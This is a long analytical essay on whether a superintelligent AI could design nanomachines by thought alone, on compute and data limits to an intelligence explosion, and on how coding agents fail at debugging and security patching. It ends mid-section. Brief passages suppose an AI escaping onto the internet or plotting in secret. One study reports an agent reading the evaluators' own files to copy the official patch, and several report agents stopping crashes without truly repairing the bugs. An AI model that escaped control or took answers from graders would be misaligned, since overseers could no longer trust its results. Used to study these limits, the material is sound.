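The head of the nanotechnology company used the simulation software daily. His team wanted to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically, and he reported that simulations which ran for days or weeks often disagreed with laboratory results. Faster methods had made very precise predictions about some reactions, which then didn't go as expected. The accurate methods need computing time that grows as the seventh power of the system's size. Chemists use them on molecules with dozens of atoms, so he was exaggerating when he said they could handle nothing bigger than helium, but they are still far too slow for a whole machine.

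He thought an AI might well train a better approximation, but he doubted that it could determine whether the approximation was any good without new experiments. It could test its model against published results, but some of those are wrong, and millions of different models might fit the rest about equally well.

One reader kept asking why a superintelligence couldn't avoid this limit. He suggested it might notice patterns in the existing data that people had missed, prove simplifications from theory, or find a narrow class of designs that follow easy rules. He added that people's failure to find a solution in eighty years doesn't mean there isn't one. The nanotechnologist accepted that good approximations might exist, but insisted that nobody could find and verify them by thought alone. The reader found that hard to believe and said the nanotechnologist had given no evidence for it.

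A second defender proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, think for a billion years. They have 10^30 computer operations for simulations but can't run any useful experiments. The defender gave them about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable still. The nanotechnologist gave them no chance and answered with the argument about fingers.

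The 10^30 operations wouldn't be enough even to write down the exact state of 100 two-state particles, so the team would have to rely almost entirely on approximations and its own thinking. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, which is a rough and disputed figure, 10,000 brains would do about 3 × 10^35 operations in a billion years, or 300,000 times as many as the team's computers are allowed. The team is therefore a poor stand-in for an AI that has only 10^30 operations for everything, including its thinking. The nanotechnologist estimated that 10^30 operations would take the largest supercomputer of the time 30,000 years, and the defender agreed that an AI plotting in secret would have fewer.

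The 40% is an intuition, as the defender more or less said. He thinks it is very hard to rule out anything that physics allows, and believes that the same team, given the books of 1900 and plenty of video, could have designed aeroplanes and probably rockets without running any tests. The nanotechnologist objected that this comparison picks inventions we already know are possible. There might be no practical route from today's tools to the machines he hopes to build. That objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the nanotechnologist's certainty that the team would fail.

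### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

An inventor needs only one machine that works and can look for it among the designs she understands best, so she doesn't have to predict what every possible machine would do. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology, emphasises this in his book *Radical Abundance*, where he writes that engineers avoid the unknown, which scientists look for. A reader quotes the book at length in a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*.

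Drexler accepts that chaos makes some outcomes unpredictable. On a pool table, every collision magnifies the small errors in a ball's path, and after ten or so collisions even thermal motion would make the outcome random. Water flowing through a pipe is chaotic too, and nobody can predict its swirls, but the pipe still works because it keeps them within bounds and nothing depends on their details. Similarly, nobody understands metal fatigue perfectly, so designers keep aircraft wings from breaking off by making them stronger than they think necessary.

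Other readers described how theory could replace some experiments. A designer can check a fast, rough simulation against a slow, accurate one on a small system, or against measurements that are already online, such as how water heats up. She needs detailed physics only for the basic parts. Engineers simulate the flow of charge inside a transistor in detail, but when they design a circuit with thousands of transistors, they treat each one as a simple component. The nanotechnologist partly agreed. He said fast, rough simulations are good enough for parts that are large, rigid and slow-moving, but he thought the years of laboratory work would go into making the first parts.

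The essay accepts that engineers design around what they don't know, but points out that somebody has to discover the reliable designs first, as happened with the transistor. Drexler's own examples support this. He writes that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel from physical law; engineers look it up or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. A safety margin also has to be larger than the likely error, so the designer needs some idea of how large that error might be. Designing for predictability can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it's much less clear that it can eliminate them when the parts themselves are new.

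The reader who quoted Drexler also suggested that an AI could build experiments into its plan. It would send out many designs at once, with backups and ways for the device to correct itself, so it wouldn't have to see each result before planning the next step. He wouldn't have bet at even odds on whether an AI could do this without earlier experiments, but if forced he would have bet that it could. The essay's author didn't think even 10,000 simultaneous attempts would be enough. Another reader pointed out that an AI that had escaped onto the internet would need vast computing power to design nanomachines, and might need nanomachines to build the computers.

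### A ball, a ramp and a cup

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has tested people on a much smaller problem of this kind. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023) describes his workshop, in which a metal ball rolls down a toy-car track and off the end, and participants must place a cup on the floor where it will land. They may measure anything and run parts of the system separately, but they get only one full run.

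The write-up combines several real attempts into two characters. Alison uses textbook physics. If the ball drops a height h₁ on the ramp and h₂ from there to the floor, its speed at the bottom of the ramp is √(2gh₁), and it lands at a distance

d = 2√(h₁h₂).

She gets 0.8 metres. Then she remembers that a rolling ball also spins. For a solid ball that doesn't slip, spin takes two sevenths of the energy, which shortens the distance by about 15%, to roughly 0.68 metres. The ball misses the cup. She had noticed that the track bends, but decided the effect was too hard to calculate and couldn't matter much.

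Robert remembers less physics. He films the ball falling, to check that nothing odd happens in the air, and then films it rolling down the ramp to a stop at the bottom. He sees the track bend and doesn't know what to do about it. Eventually he realises he can work out the ball's final speed by counting how many pixels it moves between video frames. At the last moment he moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

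In the comments on *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, Wentworth estimates the overall success rate at about 5–15% and attributes half of the successes to luck. About half of the people who measured the speed from video succeeded, but he remembered only four people who had tried this. Most people fail because their equations give the wrong value for one number. Chaos isn't the difficulty, since the ball lands in the same place every time.

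Readers disagreed about whether Robert had cheated. The rules explicitly allow participants to roll the ball down the ramp and stop it at the bottom. They also discourage anything longer than about half of a full run, and one reader who runs similar workshops thought this ruled out Robert's method. He asked Wentworth whether the problem could be solved without that method, and Wentworth said that doing so seemed "way harder". One participant succeeded without analysing any video. He watched the ball roll to the end of the ramp, saw the track bend, and took 10–15% off his calculated distance by feel. However, he too had seen most of a run, and his single success could have been luck.

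The exercise offers some support to both sides. Robert won by measuring, and a designer of nanomachines can't film a machine that doesn't exist yet. But Robert needed only one measurement of the ramp, because he knew from theory that only the ball's speed at the end of it mattered. A more able designer might likewise need only a few well-chosen experiments.

Wentworth points out that the first atomic bomb worked in its first full test, in 1945. Other commenters replied that its designers had tested the parts many times and had rehearsed with another material in place of the plutonium. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with two and a half times the expected force because one form of lithium in it added a great deal to the reaction. Its designers, who were among the best physicists of their time, had thought that form would contribute little.

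### What more intelligence buys

Even if there is a limit on how well anyone can do a task, a slightly better performer can gain a lot. Gwern gives the example of chess, where the 2016 ratings implied that the best program would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, ignoring draws, that becomes a 99.8% chance of winning. Similarly, a shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may take much of its rivals' business, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. Small advantages have large effects like these when agents compete or when the gains accumulate. They don't help with a task that has a fixed threshold, such as building a nanomachine that either copies itself or doesn't.

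Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He uses the economic idea of *marginal returns*, the benefit of adding a little more of one ingredient while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, Amodei argues, factors other than intelligence would limit a very intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, however fast the AI thinks. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can. He also counts the laws of physics, legal rules and human habits among the limits.

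Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because an intelligent system can invent better instruments and find faster experiments to answer the same question. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which would still mean years of laboratory work.

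## Whether an AI could make up for scarce compute and data

An AI that is short of compute could look for methods that need less of it, then use the compute it saves to look for still better methods. People already find methods that need less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. It's much less clear that such gains would continue if the supply of chips and data stopped growing.

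### What ten times the compute buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Over many orders of magnitude, this score has risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute. If T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training method, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply

score ≈ constant + 6.5 ln(A × T).

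Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 points, and so does a method that needs a tenth as much compute for the same result. Each further 15 points takes another tenfold increase, so a gain of 150 points would take ten billion times the compute. The amount of data needed grows more slowly. Under the standard recipe for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, ten times the compute requires about three times the text, but a gain of 150 points would still take 100,000 times as much text.

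Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and by one common estimate, training methods become three times as efficient each year. Under this formula, compute growth adds about ten points a year and efficiency gains add about seven. If the supply of chips froze, researchers would have to make their methods 12 to 15 times as efficient each year, instead of three times, to keep up the same pace.

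This makes very high ability seem to require a huge amount of compute, but the logarithm partly reflects the choice of scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of Epoch's score, and on that scale ten times the compute multiplies capability by about three million. Neither number measures what such a system could do. Epoch builds its index so that a model's expected result on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises. A fixed number of extra points can therefore turn a task that a model nearly always fails into one it nearly always solves, and gaining those points takes a fixed multiple of compute. Nobody knows how many points today's models would have to gain to design a nanomachine, or whether any number would be enough.

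### When thinking can replace compute

AI research takes thinking to decide what to try and compute to run the experiments. A careful researcher may learn from one experiment what a careless one learns from ten, so thinking can replace some compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

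Suppose research output Y depends on compute K and thinking L, with a weight a on compute. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With equal weights, K fixed at 1 and σ = 0.5, both exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L) = 2L / (L + 1).

However large L becomes, Y never exceeds 2. With a higher elasticity, the same extra thinking achieves far more:

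| Thinking (L) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. Below 1, the ceiling is K × a^(−σ/(1−σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights it is 2 at σ = 0.5 but 512 at σ = 0.9. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the formula to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* There, the ceiling is the greatest speed that software progress could reach on a fixed stock of chips. A ceiling of 512 would hardly feel like a limit to people living through it, so how far the elasticity is below 1 matters a great deal.

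### What AI firms' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. If firms minimise costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and r the price of compute. The slope of the fitted line is the elasticity. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that thinking replaces compute easily.

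As the leading models grow, a researcher may need larger experiments to find out whether an idea works in them. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its leading models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Under the theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

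Both versions start from the shrinking share of research spending that went to wages. In the first version, firms were switching from researchers to raw compute because it was getting cheaper. But large experiments were getting more expensive, even relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. In the second version, firms kept paying for these experiments because researchers couldn't do without them.

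The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption puts the same number on both sides of the second version's equation and implies that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed. They admit that the resulting estimate could be "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for work other than final training runs. An error in the ratio that was the same every year wouldn't bias the elasticity estimate, but a change in the ratio over the decade could.

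The first version's result is also uncertain. Using only the years from 2020 onwards, the elasticity drops to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, although it implies a ceiling and the original estimate does not. With equal weights the ceiling would be about 300, so the difference might not matter in practice for some time.

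Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Using AI workers instead of human ones could make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

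### Whether better methods pay for further improvement

Assuming that compute is fixed may understate what an AI could do, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this to argue that AI progress could keep accelerating without new hardware. It estimates that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles about every six months.

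That helps only if experiments don't grow to use up the savings. A firm that always trains the largest model it can afford will use a better algorithm to train a more capable model, and improving that model will then take experiments that use as much compute as before. The firm could instead keep its models at the same level of capability for a while and use the saved compute for research. However, some improvements work better in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought concedes that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this could very plausibly prevent a runaway acceleration.

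Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI progress would have to raise research productivity to sustain itself. In recent years research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, so a 1% increase in effort has come with about a 1% increase in efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's score, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. They also think this figure has been rising, so the result doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

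A simple count of AI workers can mislead, since it implies that enough first-year students would do better research than the best researcher alive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, with unlimited compute to run on. The tasks left to people still limit research to

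(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could produce alone, where σ now measures how well one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about six times if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Progress sustains itself only if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of his simulations. But his model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so an AI could pass both of his tests and still run into the shortage that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

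### Learning to make chips without seeing a factory

An AI that overcame a shortage of compute might still know too little about the work people wanted it to do. Chip-making is a good test because much of the knowledge is private. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Textbooks and patents explain the physics and the machines, but TSMC keeps its exact settings and its records of what went wrong secret, and some of what its engineers know has never been written down.

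In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, imagines every TSMC employee wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. Reed expects that collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and researchers would need more time to work out how to use this kind of data. These delays might add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated tasks for training AI models, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits this work, and that anyone who hurries will "just produce slop".

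In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed (2026) makes the stronger claim that an AI confined to a data centre can't become good at most real work. He argues that models acquire skills by practising them, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it. An AI that had read everything published about chip-making would therefore be like a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work.

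The usual answer is that a better learner would need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, although the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Reed replies that a better learner gains nothing where there is no relevant data. Suppose that to learn a job, an ordinary AI needs the production records of 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) and a much better one needs only 100. If no records are public, neither can learn the job from public data.

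Reed doesn't think a simulated factory would solve this. Researchers who had never seen the real factory couldn't tell which of the simulation's errors mattered, and the AI might become excellent at running the simulation rather than the real factory. His title refers to this problem, which is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He adds that some data, such as what customers will choose when offered a new product, doesn't exist until people act.

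Data on the chips TSMC already makes does exist, though, but the AI lacks access to it. Reed's argument that there is nothing to learn from applies better to a manufacturing process that nobody has run. But TSMC's own engineers don't have data on such a process either, and they still develop new processes by combining what they know with trials.

Forethought's reply distinguishes a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced expert players of both games. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore develop a more efficient learner on digital tasks, check that it works on very different ones, and test it on a few real jobs before using it in a factory.

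These examples show that learning methods can transfer, but AlphaZero could play a practically unlimited number of games, and researchers had vast collections of images and sound to train models on. Neither case shows that a method will learn quickly where practice is slow and scarce. Human learning is better evidence, since the same brain can master hunting or string theory. Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's plan includes a few such problems, which partly addresses his doubt, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Reed also suspects that most of the recent gains in efficiency came from better data, so they don't show that models are learning more from each example. Forethought agrees that better data may explain a large part of the gains, but expects automated researchers to find a more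 efficient learner because humans prove that one is possible.

Forethought does think that data would slow AI down. Much of today's best training data comes from human experts, and an AI that had surpassed them would have to create better examples itself. It would also have to learn the methods it invented without the millions of explanations and programs that people have written for existing ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time a runaway acceleration takes. For example, if successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, which is still an acceleration. But this assumes that every improvement is slowed by the same proportion. If they took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

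To teach AI real jobs, Forethought suggests recording 1,000 people in each occupation for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience. That experience would be less useful in a chip factory than the total suggests, because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in production. The recordings would contain thousands of routine decisions but barely one full cycle that showed how a change at an early step affected the finished chips. A highly efficient learner could extract more from that cycle, and TSMC's old production logs would help it a great deal if the company shared them.

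TSMC would have good reason to refuse to share its data, since rivals could use an AI that had learned its methods. Forethought proposes that AI companies pay very high prices for such data, or train a separate model that only the data's owner may use. It expects firms in most competitive industries to accept some such deal, because those that refused would lose to rivals that accepted. TSMC has few rivals at the leading edge, so it would face less of this pressure.

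## How models do at finding and fixing faults in existing code

Programmers publish much of the kind of information that a chipmaker like TSMC keeps secret. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, anyone can read old versions of programs, bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs. A shortage of training data is therefore less likely to explain why models fail at debugging than why they fail at chip-making, although the public record usually shows the finished fix without the search that led to it.

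Debugging has five steps. An engineer first *reproduces* the fault by finding a way to make it happen on demand. She then *locates* the code responsible, *explains* why it goes wrong, *changes* it, and *checks* that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. The agent at the online shop never reproduced the crash, so it couldn't properly check its patch.

### Where repairs go wrong

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' failed patches with the ones human developers wrote for the same problems. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the old code and the report, and its patch must then pass hidden tests. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random and gave each one three times to Claude Sonnet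 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, in a harness that offered little more than a command line.

Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed. For each of the other 243, the researchers traced the run back to the earliest mistake that mattered.

| Stage | Failures | Share | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% | Missing an unwritten rule or following a bad hint |
| Locating the code | 17 | 7% | Changing one place when several needed it |
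| Working out the repair | 90 | 37% | Fixing only half of the behaviour |
| Making the edit | 4 | 2% | Running an edit command that changes nothing |
| Passing the final tests | 61 | 25% | Breaking something else, or writing a correct patch in a form the tests reject |

The table has no separate row for reproducing the fault. The agents normally wrote a script that triggered the fault, but a script that tests only the reported symptom will also pass an incomplete repair.

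The models were good at finding the main place to change, but they failed when they missed other places that also needed changes. One task required a new setting for every kind of rule that Django, a framework for building websites, can impose on a database. The models added it to the central code but consistently missed one rule that Django keeps in a separate folder for a particular database. Finding the main place may also have been easier than usual in this sample, since 91 of the 100 tasks would take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than an hour, according to the benchmark's estimates.

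In 27 of the 71 failures of understanding, nine for each model, the model followed a misleading hint. One bug report concerned the ROC curve, which plots how many true cases a classifier catches against how many false alarms it raises as its threshold varies. The person who reported the bug suggested capping the thresholds at 1, and Gemini's patch did so. But the first threshold must be higher than any possible score, so that the classifier flags nothing and the curve starts at zero. The human developers set it to infinity.

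Half-finished repairs were the largest group at the next stage. In one case, Astropy, a library for astronomers, couldn't write a certain type of table with extra header rows. Claude fixed the code that writes these tables but not the code that reads them, so Astropy crashed when opening a file it had just written.

Editing went wrong only four times. In one case, GPT-5 had correctly worked out that a list of numbers needed sorting and ran a command to insert the extra line. The command didn't match the text in the file, so it changed nothing, and it reported no error. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 gave up on sorting the list and tried a worse idea.

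Of the 61 failures at the final stage, 21 were patches that broke something else or ran code at the wrong time. The researchers judged the other 40 to be correct repairs that the tests rejected.

Counting only the earliest mistake understates the importance of the last step, checking the patch. An agent that misunderstood a bug and then failed to check its patch properly is counted only in the first row, although a good check might have caught the mistake.

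### Mistakes that stay hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how early the fatal mistake comes and how long it goes unnoticed. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands. Some of the tasks are not debugging, such as setting up a shared folder. The seven models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2, run in three harnesses. All seven date from 2025, and most have newer successors. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis of each failure, and two people then read the run and decided the final labels.

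Half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or fewer, where a step is one piece of reasoning and one action. The median decisive mistake came at step 7. The agents typically passed the point from which they never recovered around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2 it ran a command to enter the folder. The command failed without printing anything, so GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong place and discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work and got an error because it wasn't in a project folder.

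Acting on an unchecked assumption like this was the most common cause of failure, at 31%. Ignoring a stated requirement caused another 15%. These and smaller groups, such as misreading a command's output, make up the 58% of failures in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. In another 33%, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task. In the remaining 9%, the main cause was something outside the agent's control.

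These figures are evidence against missing information as the main cause of failure on these tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether the models lack ability, because checking an assumption before building on it is itself a skill, and a model that regularly fails to do so may not have it.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one warning in time in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Some of this difference may arise because easier tasks produce clearer warnings. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Once a run could no longer succeed, agents wasted the most steps repairing the wrong thing. This was the main activity in 24% of failed runs, and those runs accounted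 for 39% of all the steps that agents took after that point.

### Stopping a crash without repairing the fault

The patch at the online shop stopped the crashes but lost customers' orders. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University measured how often models' repairs fail in a similar way. They collected 112 old security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of these bugs, 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Each bug came with a *proof of concept*, an input or short program that triggers it.

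Every patch had to pass four checks. The program still had to build from its source code. The proof of concept had to run ten times in a row without triggering the bug, because some bugs appear only occasionally. The program also had to pass the project's existing tests and the tests that the maintainers added when they fixed the bug. The agent never saw those last tests.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows why the fourth check matters. PHP's `range` function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed on the nonsensical request `range(9.9, [])`. A programmer could stop the crash by making PHP report an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. This fix would pass the first three checks. But it would also reject a mixture such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The maintainers' test includes that case.

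Le and colleagues ran three Claude models once each on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. An engineer who checked only that those tests passed and the crash was gone would have accepted many of the 33. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the crash but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

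From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the success rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 17 percentage points, while the rate of stopped crashes rose by 12.5. These figures contradict the paper's claim that success on the maintainers' tests improves only marginally with newer models. The claim is closer to right when progress is measured by the reduction in failures. The share of crashes left unstopped fell by more than half, while the share of patches failing the maintainers' tests fell by less than a third.

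Some of the 33 may also be reasonable repairs. A maintainers' test can depend on a detail that nobody could have guessed from the bug report, and Le and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of the patches.

### What the agent knew about each bug

In one experiment with Sonnet 4.0, Le and colleagues gave the agent the exact commands for building and testing each program. On the C and C++ bugs, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. C and C++ projects each have their own build arrangements, and an agent that can't build the program can't reproduce the crash or test a repair. The results barely changed in Go (from 73% to 69%) and Rust (from 80% to 84%), where nearly all projects build with the same standard commands and the agent could work out most of the instructions itself.

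The 20-point gain amounts to five more bugs out of 25, in a single run. On the maintainers' tests, the same instructions raised the number of successful repairs from seven to nine. They helped the agent stop crashes more than they helped it write the repair the maintainers wanted. How much of the original shortfall came from poor set-up is disputed.

In a second experiment, the agent also received the proof of concept. For Go, this was a short, readable program that showed which function failed and how. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, and its success on the maintainers' tests rose from 42% to 48%. For C and C++, the proof of concept was usually a file of raw data that crashed the program, and neither figure changed. The agent already had a crash report pointing to the faulty line, so the file added almost no new information.

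Sometimes the agent could find the answer itself. Le and colleagues demonstrated this with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, in runs that they kept separate from the results above:

- With web search switched on, the agent looked up the official fix within its first four actions and wrote a patch along the same lines.
- With the project's full history in the folder, it searched for an earlier fix of a related bug and copied the change almost line for line.
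- With access to the evaluators' own files, it found the path to the official patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly.

As Le and colleagues say, a good engineer would search the history for a bug that had come back. The people who left the answer there were at fault. But when an agent succeeds this way, we learn very little about whether it could have found the bug on its own.

The set-up could also make an agent look worse than it was. Claude Code used a second model to check whether each command was safe, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes before running. The agent could run out of time on projects that needed many commands, and its log didn't show the delay. In another case, the agent wrote a correct repair and, as instructed, a test to go with it. The maintainers' test changed the same lines as the agent's test,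 so the evaluation software couldn't add the maintainers' test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected as many as 32% of the bugs in one full run, until the researchers began restoring the test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

### Newer models and harder checks

Newer models can still stop a crash without repairing the bug. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's Codex harness, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an existing benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities. But the benchmark checked each patch with a single crashing input, so the model may have merely suppressed the crashes. The bugs were also public, so it may have remembered the official patches.

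*PatchBench* has 213 tasks with stricter checks, and transplants each bug so that a memorised patch is less useful. According to a blog post about the benchmark, *Why 1-in-4 Agent Vulnerability Fixes Is a Memorised Patch* (2026), the best three of 11 agents stopped more than 97% of the crashes but solved only 57–59% of the tasks. Le and colleagues found a similar result for Opus 4.7 with different bugs and tests.

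*SecProbe* (2026) is a harder test still, with 353 tasks in which agents must find and repair vulnerabilities. No agent fully succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. GLM-5.3, an open model, reached 28% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26%. On a scale where a complete repair scores 100, the agents raised the code's average score from 44.5 to between 51 and 76, depending on the agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97% on one benchmark of security repairs and 26% on another. A success rate for "fixing vulnerabilities" therefore means little unless we know what counted as a fix. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their checks, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much strict checking alone lowers a score.

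### Repairing scientific software

Scientific code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks built from 98 software projects in 20 fields, the largest of which is chemistry. One task involves two descriptions of the same crystal. Scientists describe a crystal by a small repeating cell, which they can choose in more than one way, but the calculated energy must not depend on the choice. The agent sees some tests while it works, and hidden tests then check other cases.

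The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed every hidden test on 47.9% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three scored above 96% on the visible tests. Their failures were often partial, since Opus 5 passed about 75% of the hidden tests on an average task, but code that fails only some of the tests could still lead a scientist to publish a wrong result.

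Xu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Of the 58 they could classify for Opus 5, 24 came from a wrong or incomplete scientific idea, 21 were repairs that worked in one part of the program but not in the parts connected to it, and 11 handled the visible case but didn't extend the same principle to others. Only two treated just the symptom, compared with 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71. Suppressing symptoms is therefore not common to all leading models, at least on these tasks.

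The researchers built some tasks from a known bug and others from a scientific puzzle whose cause the agent had to discover. All eight agents did better on the puzzles than on the known bugs. Opus 5, for example, solved 65% of the puzzles and 38% of the known bugs. This suggests that locating and explaining a fault aren't always the hardest steps, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary software. It doesn't prove that discovering a cause is easy for models, because the two groups of tasks came from different programs and had different hidden tests.

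Xu and colleagues also tested whether scientific advice would help, on 91 tasks where they could separate the advice from the rest of the material. The advice included relevant equations, expected properties and suggested approaches to the repair. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 tasks with the advice and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. In some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, the advice seems to have led the model to settle on one explanation too early. But with only one run per task in each condition, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the advice gave GPT-5.6 Sol no clear benefit.

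### Scores that are too high

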